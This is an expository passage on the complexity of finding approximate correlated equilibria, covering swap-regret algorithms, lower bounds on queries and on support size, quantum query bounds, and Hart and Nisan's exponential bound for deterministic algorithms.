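At ε = ½, the time-scale method needs thousands of times fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's method, but at ε = ¼ it needs almost a hundred million times more. Blum and Mansour's method needs only four times as many rounds when the error is halved. With these constants, the time-scale method needs fewer rounds at ε = ½ once a player has about 60 million actions, but at ε = ¼ only once a player has about 9 × 10²⁰. Dagan and colleagues put the crossover, up to constants, at ε of about log log m/log m.

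In games with sequences of moves, ln m grows only in proportion to the number of situations, so a logarithmic dependence on m reduces exponential time to polynomial time. Peng and Rubinstein show that a player can run Hedge over all the plans without listing them. For any fixed ε, players can therefore reach an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game in time polynomial in the size of the game. In this equilibrium, the mediator recommends entire plans before play begins.

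### From pure queries to payoff estimates

The learners need each action's average payoff against the other players' current distributions. A mixed query would return this average directly. With pure queries, an algorithm can estimate it in every round by sampling.

1. Draw K profiles from the players' current distributions.
2. For each player i, each action j and each drawn profile a, look up uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ), the payoff of j against the others' drawn actions.
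3. Average the K payoffs for each i and j, and give player i's learners these m averages as the payoffs of the round.

Peng and Rubinstein take K of order log²(nm)/ε³, which makes all n·m·T averages accurate to within ε/4 with high probability. As in Goldberg and Roth's algorithm, the estimates and the learning then each add at most ε/2 to a player's regret. The average of the players' joint distributions over the T rounds is then an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, and drawing profiles from it gives an explicit list without any further queries. The total number of look-ups is n·m·K·T, or

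nm·(log nm)^O(1/ε).

When each pure query returns all n payoffs, the players can avoid the factor n by sharing samples, as in the repaired version of Goldberg and Roth's algorithm. The factor m is unavoidable. If one of a player's actions always has payoff 1 and the others always have payoff 0, an algorithm has to find that action, which takes about m/2 look-ups on average.

For two players, this was the first algorithm that could find an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium without reading essentially the whole table. The advance is mainly theoretical, though, because with the constants in these proofs and ε = ½, the algorithm looks up fewer payoffs than the table contains only once each player has around 10¹⁷ actions.

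Coarse correlated equilibria of two-player games take far fewer payoff queries to find. Ganor and Karthik C. S. credit Goldberg and Roth with a randomised algorithm that needs O(m log m) queries for constant ε. Hedge needs on the order of log m rounds with 2m look-ups each. With a million actions each and ε = 0.1, simulating Hedge takes about 22,000 rounds and 44 billion look-ups, roughly 2% of the 2 trillion payoffs in the table. Blum and Mansour's method would have to read the whole table many times.

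The time-scale method also limits how many bits two players must exchange to agree on an equilibrium when each knows only their own payoffs. Ganor and Karthik C. S. had proved that the players need on the order of m bits when ε is at most 1/(24m³), and had left the case of constant ε open. Peng and Rubinstein showed that (log m)^O(1/ε) bits are enough. In their protocol, the row player runs the time-scale method and in each round sends a random sample of actions from their current distribution. The column player replies with the best response to the sample. The method keeps the row player's swap regret low. The column player's swap regret is also low because each reply was nearly optimal when they made it, so no replacement rule could improve their replies by much.

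### Lower bounds on swap regret

Blum and Mansour proved that a player who must choose a single action each round, even at random, can't keep total swap regret below the order of √(Tm) against an opponent who reacts to past play. They asked whether a player could do better by playing probability distributions over actions and measuring regret from the probabilities. The time-scale method does better this way, so it can succeed in far fewer than m rounds.

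Even then, the exponential dependence on 1/ε is necessary. Peng and Rubinstein prove that, for any learner, some sequence of payoffs makes the average swap regret at least of the order of

min{1/log T, √(m^(1−o(1))/T)},

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as m grows. To reach an average of ε, a learner therefore needs either 2^Ω(1/ε) rounds or nearly m/ε² rounds. Each option corresponds to one of the two methods. The main remaining gap is that the time-scale method has log m in the base of its exponential and the lower bound does not. Dagan and colleagues found a similar trade-off independently, with a smaller exponent of order ε^(−1/3).

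Peng and Rubinstein's hard sequence arranges the actions on a tree, with two actions at each leaf. An opponent visits the leaves in order. An action's payoff is higher the longer the path to its leaf matches the path to the current leaf, and the action incurs a penalty once the opponent has passed its leaf. A learner can play an action at three different times, and in each case a replacement rule would increase the learner's payoff.

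- **After its turn.** The action now pays the penalty, so switching to the last action in the order is better.
- **During its turn.** One of the two actions at the leaf pays slightly more often, but the visit ends before the learner can tell which. A rule chosen with hindsight picks the better one.
- **Before its turn.** Actions in the branch that the opponent is currently visiting pay a little more, so replacing the action with one of them gains now. It would lose later, when the action's own turn comes, but the opponent sometimes skips the rest of a branch at random, and then only the gain remains.

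The tree has on the order of log T levels, and one level changes the payoff by about 1/log T, which gives the first term of the bound.

These lower bounds apply to a learner who faces arbitrary opponents. An algorithm that simulates every player controls how they all play, and the players can do much better if they all use a suitable rule and see expected payoffs.

Anagnostides and colleagues consider the question essentially settled for normal-form games, which list every action separately. Their work on concave games extends the lower bound to extensive-form games, where the opponent has less freedom because payoffs must fit the tree of moves. They simulate the many separate actions of the earlier construction with random plans that hardly overlap. If the tree has d endpoints, a learner who plays for fewer than about exp(min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}) rounds can't guarantee swap regret below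 ε. The number of rounds needed therefore can't be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

Other advances in 2026 leave the normal-form bounds unchanged. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies players who choose points from a general convex set in d dimensions, with only linear replacement rules. It reduces the total regret of efficient algorithms from order d⁴√T to order d√T and proves that this is the best possible. For a player who chooses probabilities for m listed actions, Blum and Mansour's bound of order √(Tm log m) is already smaller. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reduces swap regret from order T^(2/3) to about √T for a learner who picks a single number and suffers a convex loss, such as the squared error of a forecast.

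### Quantum queries

A quantum computer can query many profiles at once in superposition, so it can find one marked item among m with about √m queries, where an ordinary search needs about m/2. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games*, obtain a similar speed-up for equilibria, using queries that each return one player's payoff. The table compares the bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors in the row for coarse equilibria.

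| | Ordinary queries | Quantum queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated equilibrium** | nm·(log nm)^O(1/ε) | n√m·(log nm)^O(1/ε) |
| **Coarse correlated equilibrium** | nm/ε² | n√m/ε^2.5 |

For correlated equilibria, Li and colleagues run the time-scale method with a quantum subroutine that samples actions directly from Hedge's distribution, so they never compute a full list of m payoffs. The output is a quantum state, and measuring it produces a profile drawn from the equilibrium. Their algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria instead outputs an ordinary description of the distribution. They also prove that both problems require Ω(n√m) quantum queries, by hiding a separate search problem in each player's payoffs. Their algorithms' dependence on n and m is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires ε to be below both 1/3 and 2/(3n), so the limit on ε shrinks as players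 are added beyond two.

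## How many strategy profiles an approximate equilibrium needs

An algorithm has to do more work when its output has a larger support. If all the approximate correlated equilibria of some game had huge supports, every algorithm would need a lot of work on that game, however well it chose its queries. A short list of profiles is also easy to check. Babichenko and colleagues add that people are unlikely to adopt an equilibrium that randomises over an enormous set of profiles.

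The table gives the lengths that are enough in every game, up to constant factors.

| Game | Equilibrium | Exact | ε-approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| n players, two actions each | correlated or coarse correlated | n | log n/ε² |
| Two players, m actions each | coarse correlated | m | log m/ε² |
| Two players, m actions each | correlated | m² | log² m/ε⁴ |

Some games need lists of about these lengths, but in the approximate two-action case the known lower bound is smaller by a factor of log(1/ε).

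An exact equilibrium can need a long list of profiles because it can require very precise probabilities. Babichenko and colleagues construct a two-action game from separate pairs of players. In the only equilibrium of the i-th pair, each partner plays their first action with probability exactly 2⁻ⁱ. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of the listed profiles in which the partner plays that action, so different subsets of the list must add up to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If a profile's weight is its probability divided by the smallest of these sums, the subsets must have total weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A total of 1 requires a profile with weight at most 1. That profile can't reach 2 alone, so there must be a second with weight at most 2. Together they weigh at most 3, so a total of 4 requires a third profile. By the same reasoning, fifty pairs need at least fifty profiles. If a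 small error is acceptable, the mediator can replace the tiny probabilities with 0.

### Sampling from an equilibrium

In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994), Lipton and Young proved that a player in a zero-sum game can play near-optimally by choosing uniformly from a short list of actions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c actions, a list of ln c/(2δ²) actions is enough to do at most δ worse than with an optimal strategy. This length doesn't depend on how many actions the player has. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

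This suits the auxiliary game between the mediator and the deviator. In a two-action game with n players, the mediator chooses among 2ⁿ profiles, but the deviator has only 2n options, each consisting of a player and an action for that player to commit to. The mediator's list therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of 2n.

The proof draws k profiles at random from an exact correlated equilibrium and gives each of them weight 1/k. For any one of the deviator's options, the gain at a random profile lies between −1 and 1 and is at most 0 on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the averages of independent draws, implies that the average gain over the sample reaches ε with probability at most e^(−kε²/2). If

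k > 2 ln(2n)/ε²,

these probabilities add up to less than 1 over all 2n options. So there is a positive probability that no option gains ε, which means that at least one list of k profiles is an ε-approximate equilibrium. Hart and Nisan give the length as log n/(2ε²), but the gains span a range of 2, not 1, which multiplies the constant by four.

With a million players and ε = 0.1, an approximate equilibrium needs at most 2,902 strategy profiles. The general bound for exact equilibria is 2n + 1 for n players, or about two million here. At the same ε, the exact bound is smaller when there are fewer than about 730 players.

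The proof doesn't give an algorithm, because it starts from an equilibrium. Regret-based dynamics don't need one, and their bound of T = 16 ln(4n)/ε² rounds gives 24,323 profiles for a million players, only about 8.4 times as many as sampling from an equilibrium. Hart and Nisan call this remarkable and conclude that the dynamics converge as fast as possible, up to a constant factor. That conclusion holds only if some games need about this many profiles, which nobody had proved at the time.

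### Does the list have to grow with the number of players?

Babichenko and colleagues asked whether a list of profiles whose length depends only on ε is enough for every two-action game. The obvious counterexample, in which players form pairs and each pair plays matching pennies, doesn't work, because a mediator who gives every pair the same instructions needs only four profiles, one for each combination of two coins. If everyone instead tosses their own coin, a sample of far fewer than log n profiles will almost certainly include someone who always shows the same side, which their partner could exploit.

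Balko, Grebík and colleagues reported in *Bolzano* (April 2026) that the list does have to grow with the number of players. For every ε below ½, there are two-action games with arbitrarily many players n in which any ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium needs a list of order at least log n/(ε² log(1/ε)). Martin Balko and T. Čížek obtained the theorem with the help of Bolzano, an open-source research system in which several large language models work on a problem in parallel while another checks their work and records what is correct. A human researcher suggested the direction of the proof. The system established the dependence on n in its first round of work and improved the dependence on ε over three more rounds.

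In their game, the players form s teams of s − 1 members, so n = s(s − 1). Everyone plays 0 or 1, and a team's parity is the parity of the sum of its members' actions. For every two teams, a member of one plays against a member of the other. One of these two players gets 1 if the teams have the same parity, and the other gets 1 if the parities differ.

A player who changes their action always changes their team's parity, and therefore the winner. So whenever committing to 0 would lose, committing to 1 would win, and one of the two wins at least half the time. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, both opponents must then win with probability at least ½ − ε, so any two teams have the same parity with probability between ½ − ε and ½ + ε.

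In a list of k profiles, each team's parities form a string of k zeros and ones. No two teams can have the same string, because their parities would then always agree. There are only 2ᵏ strings, so k is at least log₂ s, which is more than ½ log₂ n. With 1,000 teams, or 999,000 players, the list needs at least 10 profiles, whatever their probabilities. The stronger bound applies to lists with equal weights, where any two strings must differ in nearly half their places. A result from coding theory limits how many strings of a given length can do so.

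For fixed ε, the record of regret-based dynamics is therefore within a constant factor of the shortest list that works in every two-action game.

### Why sampling fails for correlated equilibria with many actions

With m actions per player, the same sampling proof gives coarse correlated equilibria with

k > 2 ln(nm)/ε²

profiles, because there are n·m commitments to check. For two players with a million actions each and ε = 0.1, that is again 2,902 profiles out of 10¹².

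An example of Althöfer's shows that the logarithm of m is necessary. Player 1 picks a number from 1 to 2b, and player 2 picks a set of b of these numbers and wins if it contains player 1's number. If player 1 picks uniformly at random, player 2 wins half the time. But if the list uses at most b different numbers for player 1, some set contains them all, and player 2 can always win by committing to it. The list therefore needs more than b profiles for an error below ¼. Player 2 has fewer than 4ᵇ sets to choose from, so b is at least of order log m.

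For correlated equilibria, the proof has to cover all of each player's mᵐ replacement rules, and the required length rises to 2(m ln m + ln n)/ε². For two players with a thousand actions each and ε = 0.1, that length is about 1.4 million, more than the one million profiles in the game.

A better proof can't fix this for samples from an arbitrary equilibrium. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) gives a counterexample based on matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails and also names one of M labels, which don't affect the payoffs. The mediator tosses a separate fair coin for each player and tells both players the same random label. This is an exact correlated equilibrium because the label contains no information about the coins.

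Suppose M = 1,000 and we draw 1,000 profiles. About 368 labels will come up exactly once, since each label does so with probability close to 1/e. Each of these labels reveals exactly what the opponent plays in the list of sampled profiles. One of the two players loses at least half of these 368 rounds, and a replacement rule could turn each of those losses into a win, so that player's swap regret is at least about 0.18. The same list is a good approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who must commit in advance can't use the labels.

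### Choosing which equilibrium to sample from

Babichenko and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling from an equilibrium in which each player uses few actions. If a player is only ever recommended b different actions, the effect of a replacement rule depends only on how it replaces those b actions, so the number of rules to check falls from mᵐ to mᵇ.

Babichenko and colleagues first show that every game has an approximate Nash equilibrium of this kind. They start from an exact Nash equilibrium, draw b actions for each player from that player's equilibrium strategy, and let the player choose uniformly from those b draws. It is enough for b to be of order (log m + log n)/ε², up to a term for log(1/ε). Earlier bounds grew at least in proportion to n, because combining the draws of n players creates bⁿ profiles that are far from independent. Babichenko and colleagues divide these profiles into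 groups of b in which no draw occurs twice. Each group is then an independent sample, and its average payoff is close to the true one with a probability that doesn't depend on n.

Sampling profiles from this approximate Nash equilibrium gives an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium with a list of order

log m · (log m + log n)/ε⁴,

again up to log(1/ε). One factor of log m/ε² comes from the number of rules, and the other from the number of actions each player uses.

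In a two-player zero-sum game, the second round of sampling is unnecessary. By Lipton and Young's theorem, each player has a list of 2 ln m/ε² actions that is within ε/2 of optimal. If both players pick from their lists independently, a recommendation carries no information about the other player's action, and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, each player needs 2,764 actions, and the pairs form about 7.6 million profiles, compared with 2,902 for the coarse version.

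Short lists are easy to find for coarse correlated equilibria by running regret-based dynamics until the error is ε/2, sampling from the record, and checking the result, repeating if necessary. For correlated equilibria, Babichenko and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for lists of order (m log m + log n)/ε², since that many draws from any equilibrium are enough. They didn't know whether a polynomial-time algorithm could find the special equilibrium that gives the shorter lists. Finding the shortest list for an exact correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games.

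### A random game with no short list

In November 2026, Soleymani and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, correlation reduces the number of profiles by only a constant factor compared with the product of two short strategies. For small enough ε and large enough m, some zero-sum games have no ε-approximate correlated equilibrium with fewer than c·log² m/ε⁴ profiles, where c is a positive constant. The best previous lower bound for two players was of order log m/ε². Because a correlated distribution doesn't have to include every combination, that bound left open the possibility that correlation could reduce the number of profiles to about its square root.

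The game is an m × m table in which a fair coin decides, for each cell, which player gets 1 and which gets 0. Suppose the row player can infer from a recommendation that the column player will play one of 20 particular columns. A given row wins against all 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With a million rows, there is about a 60% chance that at least one wins against all 20.

More generally, suppose each recommendation leaves the opponent equally likely to play any of s actions. A typical row wins against about half of them, but the best of m random rows wins with probability about ½ + √((log m)/s), up to a constant factor on the square root. The same holds for the column player. The payoffs from following the recommendations always add up to 1, so at least one player gets at most ½ and can gain order √((log m)/s) by replacing each recommendation with the best substitute.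 To keep this gain below ε, s must be at least of order (log m)/ε².

Both players need this much uncertainty, so each column on the list must appear with at least s different rows, and each of those rows must appear with at least s different columns. The list therefore has at least s² profiles, which is of order log² m/ε⁴. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, s profiles can be enough, each with a different row and a different column. Each recommendation then reveals the opponent's action, but players can't exploit this because they commit before seeing their recommendations.

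The full proof also handles lists with unequal probabilities. For each recommendation, it separates the roughly log m most likely replies from the rest. Some row wins against nearly all of the first group and does unusually well against the second. An inequality about matrices then shows that a short list can't keep these advantages small for both players at once.

A single random game must also work against every short list at once. For one particular set of probabilities, the argument fails with probability at most about e^(−m^(3/4)), and the proof has to cover roughly e^(√m·log m) essentially different sets. This works for lists of up to √m profiles, so the theorem covers errors from about √(log m)/m^(1/8) up to a small constant. If all the unspecified constants were 1, an error of 0.1 would fall in this range only for games with more than about 10¹⁴ actions per player. For a fixed small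 ε, a symmetric version of Althöfer's game already gives a bound of order log² m, as a reviewer pointed out to Soleymani and colleagues, so what the random game adds is the dependence on ε.

### What a record of play can certify

After T rounds, the record of the actions players chose contains at most T profiles. In the random game, no record shorter than order log² m/ε⁴ is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, whatever rule the players follow and even if they coordinate. Soleymani and colleagues point out that this rules out learning algorithms that use a shorter record of realised play as proof of convergence, including those in which players observe only the payoffs they receive. For external regret, by contrast, Hedge needs only on the order of log m/ε² rounds.

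Even when players follow an exact correlated equilibrium, an outside observer may not be able to tell from a short record. In the game with labels, suppose one mediator tosses fresh coins and another has fixed the outcome for each label in advance. The second mediator's distribution is far from an equilibrium, because a player who knows the label knows what the opponent will do. But an observer can't tell the two mediators' records apart until some label comes up twice. Babichenko and colleagues use this to prove that any reliable test for correlated equilibrium needs at least √(m/2) observations, while a test for coarse correlated equilibrium needs only on the order of log m.

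These limits apply to lists of pure profiles. If an algorithm records the players' probabilities in each round, a short record can represent a distribution with a very large support. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2023) measures size this way, calling a distribution k-sparse if it is an equal mixture of k product distributions. A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium. In the zero-sum example with a million actions, one product of two lists of 2,764 actions each replaces the 7.6 million profiles.

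## Why deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries

Every two-action game has an approximate correlated equilibrium supported on a small number of action profiles, and regret-based dynamics find one with few queries by randomizing in every round. Hart and Nisan prove that an algorithm must randomize to use so few queries. Their Theorem A shows that, for any fixed ε below ½, a deterministic algorithm that finds an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium in every two-action game with payoffs of 0 or 1 needs 2^Ω(n) queries in the worst case.

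Hartline's argument that no deterministic rule keeps regret low only partly explains why deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries, because it assumes an opponent can change the payoffs from round to round. The payoffs of a game are fixed, so the answer to each query stays valid. An algorithm could exploit this by querying profiles close to earlier ones, and it doesn't have to simulate learning.

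### Profiles as corners of a cube

With two actions per player, a profile is a string of n zeros and ones, or a corner of an n-dimensional cube. An edge joins two corners that differ in one player's action, so every corner has n edges, one for each player. Suppose each edge's player earns 1 at one end and 0 at the other, and draw an arrow towards the end that pays 1. Any choice of arrows gives a game, because each player's payoff at each corner belongs to only one edge. A query at a corner reveals the directions of all n arrows there, since player i's arrow leads out of the corner if player i earns 0 and into it if player i earns 1.

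A corner with only incoming arrows is a pure Nash equilibrium. An approximate correlated equilibrium requires less, but its support must include at least one corner with many incoming arrows. A player's gain from committing to 0 plus their gain from committing to 1 equals the probability that the player's arrow leads out minus the probability that it leads in, because exactly one of these commitments changes the player's action at each profile. If neither gain exceeds ε, this difference is at most 2ε. Over all n players, the average number of outgoing arrows minus incoming arrows is therefore at most 2εn. Some corner in the support has a difference no larger than this average, and since each corner has n arrows, at least (½ − ε)n of that corner's arrows lead in.

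For ε = ¼, such a corner has n/4 incoming arrows, a quarter of its total. After finding an equilibrium, an algorithm can find such a corner by querying every profile in the equilibrium's support. The complexity measure already counts these extra queries because it includes the size of the support. It is therefore enough to show that finding a corner with n/4 incoming arrows takes exponentially many queries.

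### An adversary with a weak point

The proof uses an adversary who constructs the game as the algorithm queries it. This is valid because a deterministic algorithm would have made the same queries and received the same answers if the finished game had been fixed from the start.

When the algorithm queries a corner, the adversary points all of that corner's undecided arrows outwards. The corner's incoming arrows are therefore exactly those from neighbours queried earlier. If the algorithm never queries two neighbouring corners, none of the corners it queries has an incoming arrow.

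But suppose that, in a game with 16 players, the algorithm queries all 16 neighbours of the corner where everyone plays 0. Each neighbour has an arrow towards that corner, so the corner is a pure Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm has found it with 16 queries.

An algorithm is polite here if, whenever it queries a corner, it has already queried fewer than a quarter of the corner's neighbours. (The term is Hart and Nisan's. Their definition also allows exactly a quarter, but their proof never needs that case.) Against this adversary, a polite algorithm never queries a corner with n/4 incoming arrows. It remains to show that a polite algorithm can simulate any other algorithm with few extra queries.

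### Querying threatened corners early

The simulation queries a corner before the original algorithm can surround it. The closure of a set V of queried corners is the result of repeatedly adding any corner that has more than n/8 of its neighbours in the set, until there are none left to add. The order of the additions doesn't matter, because a corner can only gain neighbours in the set as the set grows.

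In the game with 16 players, n/8 is 2, so once the algorithm has queried three neighbours of the all-0 corner, the closure includes that corner and the simulation queries it at once. The adversary then points the corner's 13 undecided arrows outwards. Three arrows lead in, one fewer than a quarter of the 16, and that number stays the same if the algorithm goes on to query the other 13 neighbours.

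Adding one corner can push others over the threshold, so the additions could continue until they fill the cube. Hart and Nisan rule this out by showing that if V has fewer than 2^(n/8 − 1) corners, its closure has at most twice as many. If the closure were larger, the set would at some point contain exactly 2|V| corners. Each added corner had more than n/8 neighbours in the set when it joined, so these 2|V| corners would have more than |V|·n/8 edges among them, which is impossible for a set this small.

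### How many edges a small set can have

In any set of k corners of the cube, the average corner has at most log₂ k neighbours in the set, by the edge-isoperimetric inequality. The set therefore contains at most ½·k·log₂ k edges. The bound is tight because fixing the actions of all but d players leaves a smaller cube of 2^d corners, each with exactly d neighbours in it. *Stability versions of Erdős-Ko-Rado type theorems, via isoperimetry* (2016) notes that only such subcubes reach the bound.

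Several mathematicians solved the problem in the 1960s and 1970s, including Hart in *A Note on the Edges of the n-Cube* (1976). Lloyd Shapley had posed it to Hart in 1974 in connection with the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power.

*Isoperimetry in product graphs* (Diskin and Samotij, 2024) extends a short proof that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one of the set's k corners is drawn uniformly at random, its entropy is log₂ k bits. This equals the uncertainty about player 1's action, plus the uncertainty about player 2's action given player 1's, and so on. Learning all the other players' actions can't increase any of these terms. Once they are known, player i's action is either certain, which contributes 0 bits, or equally likely to be 0 or 1, which contributes 1 bit. The second case occurs exactly when the neighbour in player i's direction is also in the set. The new terms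 therefore add up to the average number of neighbours a corner has in the set, which can't exceed log₂ k.

The doubled set has k = 2|V| corners, so by the inequality it has at most |V|(1 + log₂ |V|) edges. But it has more than |V|·n/8 edges, so 1 + log₂ |V| > n/8, and therefore |V| > 2^(n/8 − 1). This contradicts the assumption that V has fewer than 2^(n/8 − 1) corners.

### The polite simulation

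Each time the original algorithm makes a query, the simulation queries every corner that this query adds to the closure. Some of these corners may be neighbours, so the simulation must order its queries carefully.

1. Call the new corners the batch. The closure has fewer than 2^(n/8) corners in total, and so does the batch. By the edge-isoperimetric inequality, some corner in the batch has fewer than n/8 neighbours in it. The simulation queries this corner last.
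2. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the batch, which gives the second-to-last corner, and so on until the whole batch is in order.
3. When a corner's turn comes, at most n/8 of its neighbours are in the previous closure, since otherwise it would have belonged to that closure already. Fewer than n/8 come before it in its own batch. In total, the simulation has queried fewer than n/4 of its neighbours.

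The simulation is therefore polite and makes at most twice as many queries as the original algorithm. Every corner it queries has fewer than n/4 incoming arrows. These corners include the whole support of the algorithm's output, so the output is not a ¼-approximate equilibrium. Any deterministic algorithm that works for all games has cost at least 2^(n/8 − 1).

### Which errors the theorem covers

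Hart and Nisan state Theorem A for ε = ½, and Fearnley and colleagues repeat that figure. The statement is false under the definition in Hart and Nisan's paper, which bounds a player's gain from committing to either action. Suppose the mediator recommends "all play 0" half the time and "all play 1" the other half. A player who commits to either action departs from the recommendation only half the time, and so gains at most ½ in any game. This distribution requires no queries and has a support of two profiles.

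When summing over players, Hart and Nisan mistakenly get n/2 from adding up 2n inequalities that each have a right-hand side of ½. The correct total is n, which is a trivial bound because no corner can have more than n outgoing arrows. With ε = ¼, the total is n/2 and the rest of their proof works unchanged.

The same proof works for every ε below ½. Let δ = ½ − ε, so that the algorithm has to find a corner with δn incoming arrows. Use δn in place of n/4 in the definition of politeness, and δn/2 in place of n/8 in the closure. The lower bound becomes

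2^(δn/2 − 1) = 2^((1 − 2ε)n/4 − 1).

For ε = 0.1, this doubles with every five players, from 512 for fifty players to about 520,000 for a hundred and 5.5 × 10¹¹ for two hundred. The randomised simulation of regret-based dynamics needs at most about 8.6 million payoff look-ups on average for two hundred players. At ε = ½, the number of profiles a deterministic algorithm must query falls from exponential to two. Goldberg and Roth showed that the threshold is the same for randomised algorithms, but the number of queries they need falls only from order log n to zero.

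The figure of ½ is correct if ε bounds swap regret instead. A player's swap regret is at least the sum of their two gains, so the gains of all players total at most εn, half of what they did before. Some corner in the support then has (1 − ε)n/2 incoming arrows, which is n/4 at ε = ½. The lower bound for swap regret is 2^((1 − ε)n/4 − 1) queries, which is exponential in n for every ε below 1. The mixture of "all play 0" and "all play 1" is not a counterexample, because a player who reverses both recommendations can gain 1.

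### Exact equilibria and the unqueried region

For exact equilibria, Babichenko and Barman had already shown that a deterministic algorithm needs at least 2ⁿ/(n² + 1) queries, answering a question Hart raised in a 2011 panel discussion. For fifty players, this bound is 4.5 × 10¹¹, whereas the bound from Theorem A at ε = 0 is about 2,900.

The adversary chooses payoffs so that at every queried profile, the players' gains from switching actions add up to exactly 1. In an exact correlated equilibrium, the average of this total is at most 0, so no equilibrium can consist only of queried profiles. What a player gains by switching, they lose by switching back, so the gains can be treated as a flow between profiles that differ in one player's action. Each queried profile produces one unit of flow and passes on whatever flows into it. The adversary can always arrange this if the profile has an unqueried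 neighbour to send the flow to.

When a query cuts off a pocket of unqueried corners from the rest, any flow that has entered the pocket must still get out, so the adversary immediately sets the pocket's undecided gains. It connects the pocket's corners and the queried corner by a tree of edges to an unqueried corner in the main region. Working from the tips of the tree towards that corner, it sets each gain along the tree so that every corner on the way produces one unit. It sets all other undecided gains inside the pocket to 0, and the whole flow ends up in the main region.

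This requires a main region that persists as the algorithm makes queries. Any set C of at most half the corners has at least |C|/n edges leading out of it. Suppose the algorithm has queried q corners and every connected region of the remaining 2ⁿ − q contains at most half the cube. Then at least (2ⁿ − q)/n edges lead from these regions to queried corners. Each queried corner has only n edges, so n·q ≥ (2ⁿ − q)/n, and therefore q ≥ 2ⁿ/(n² + 1). With fewer queries, some region contains more than half of all corners, and this is the main region. Successive main regions overlap because each contains more than half the corners, so each one lies inside the one before.

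When the algorithm gives its output, more than half of the cube's corners are still in the main region, and at least a third of all corners are ones where no gain has been settled. The adversary can then finish in two ways.

- **The output puts more than 1/6 of its probability on untouched corners.** The adversary picks a player. On the untouched corners, one of the player's two actions has a probability of at least 1/12. The adversary makes switching away from it there so profitable that no loss at the settled corners can outweigh the gain.
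- **The output puts at most 1/6 there.** Some untouched corner then has a probability of at most ½ · 2⁻ⁿ. The adversary sends the entire flow to it. The total gain is 1 at every other corner and 1 − 2ⁿ at this one, so its average under the output is at least 1 − 2ⁿ · ½ · 2⁻ⁿ = ½, and the output is not an equilibrium.

The edge-isoperimetric inequality guarantees at least |C| edges leaving any set C of at most half the corners, instead of |C|/n, so the same argument works for any number of queries below 2ⁿ/(6n). For fifty players, that is about 3.8 × 10¹² queries.

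These strong bounds rely on an exponentially large range of payoffs. If one corner absorbs 2ⁿ − 1 units over n edges, some player's payoffs differ by at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n. Once payoffs are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, a total gain of one unit becomes negligible, so the argument doesn't extend to approximate equilibria. Theorem A avoids this problem because every gain along its arrows is 1 or −1.

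### Long outputs in compact form

Babichenko and Barman's bound counts only queries, but the proof of Theorem A also counts the support of the output. One might try to get around Theorem A with a deterministic algorithm that outputs a short description of a distribution over exponentially many profiles, such as a mixture of a few product distributions.

Hart and Nisan show that this gains little, because an accurate algorithm must put little probability on profiles it hasn't queried. Suppose player 1 earns at most α at every queried profile and at every profile player 1 could reach from one of these by switching actions. Then the output puts a probability of at most 2(α + ε) on the other profiles. If it put more there, the ones where player 1 plays some particular action, say 0, would have a total probability above α + ε. Two games can agree on everything the algorithm has seen and differ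 only at these other profiles. In the first, player 1 earns 0 at all of them. In the second, player 1 earns 0 there for playing 0 and 1 for playing 1. The algorithm gives the same output in both games, but player 1 gains more from committing to 1 in the second, by more than α + ε. The gain in the first game is at least −α, since no payoff there exceeds α, so the gain in the second exceeds ε.

To use this when payoffs are large, one multiplies them all by a small α before passing them to the algorithm. The output has an error of up to ε/α in the original game, but almost all of its probability is on the queried profiles and player 1's alternatives to them. Deleting the rest and scaling up the remaining probabilities gives an explicit list of at most twice as many profiles as queries. With α of order √ε, the list's error is also of order √ε. For example, an algorithm with a compact output and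 an error of 0.001 yields a list with an error below 0.1, using at most three times as many queries. Theorem A then applies to the list.

The conversion loses accuracy, so it can't cover values of ε just below ½. The adversary from Theorem A can cover them if it waits for the algorithm's output before finishing the game. At that point, arrows between two corners outside the closure are still undecided. The adversary points all of a player's undecided arrows towards the same action, chosen to make the player's gain from committing to it as large as possible. This gain is at least the average over the two possible choices. For a corner drawn from the output, that average is half the probability that the player's arrow leads out, minus half the probability that it leads in, where an undecided arrow counts as leading out at both ends. Fewer than δn arrows lead in at a corner in the closure, and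 at most δn/2 at a corner outside it. Averaged over the players, the gain is therefore more than ½(1 − 2δ) = ε, so at least one player gains more than ε. The lower bound of 2^((1 − 2ε)n/4 − 1) thus holds for the number of queries alone, whatever form the output takes.

The table gives the errors for which a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries, or an exponentially long list.

| Error measured by | Output is a list of profiles | Output in any form |
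|---|---|---|
| External regret | every ε < ½ | every ε < ½ |
| Swap regret | every ε < 1 | every ε < ½ |

A compact output helps only in the bottom row, for ε between ½ and 1, where the algorithm can make no queries and have every player toss a fair coin. But no deterministic algorithm can find a short list that does equally well in every game.

### What random play avoids

In the adversary's game for ε = ¼, more than three quarters of the players would gain by switching at every profile the algorithm has queried. These profiles are very unusual, because every arrow leaves one corner and enters another, so the average corner has as many incoming arrows as outgoing ones. The adversary can make the queried corners bad only because there are so few of them. With fifty players, the closure contains fewer than 2^6.25 (about 76) of the roughly 10¹⁵ corners, so a profile drawn uniformly at random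 is almost never among them.

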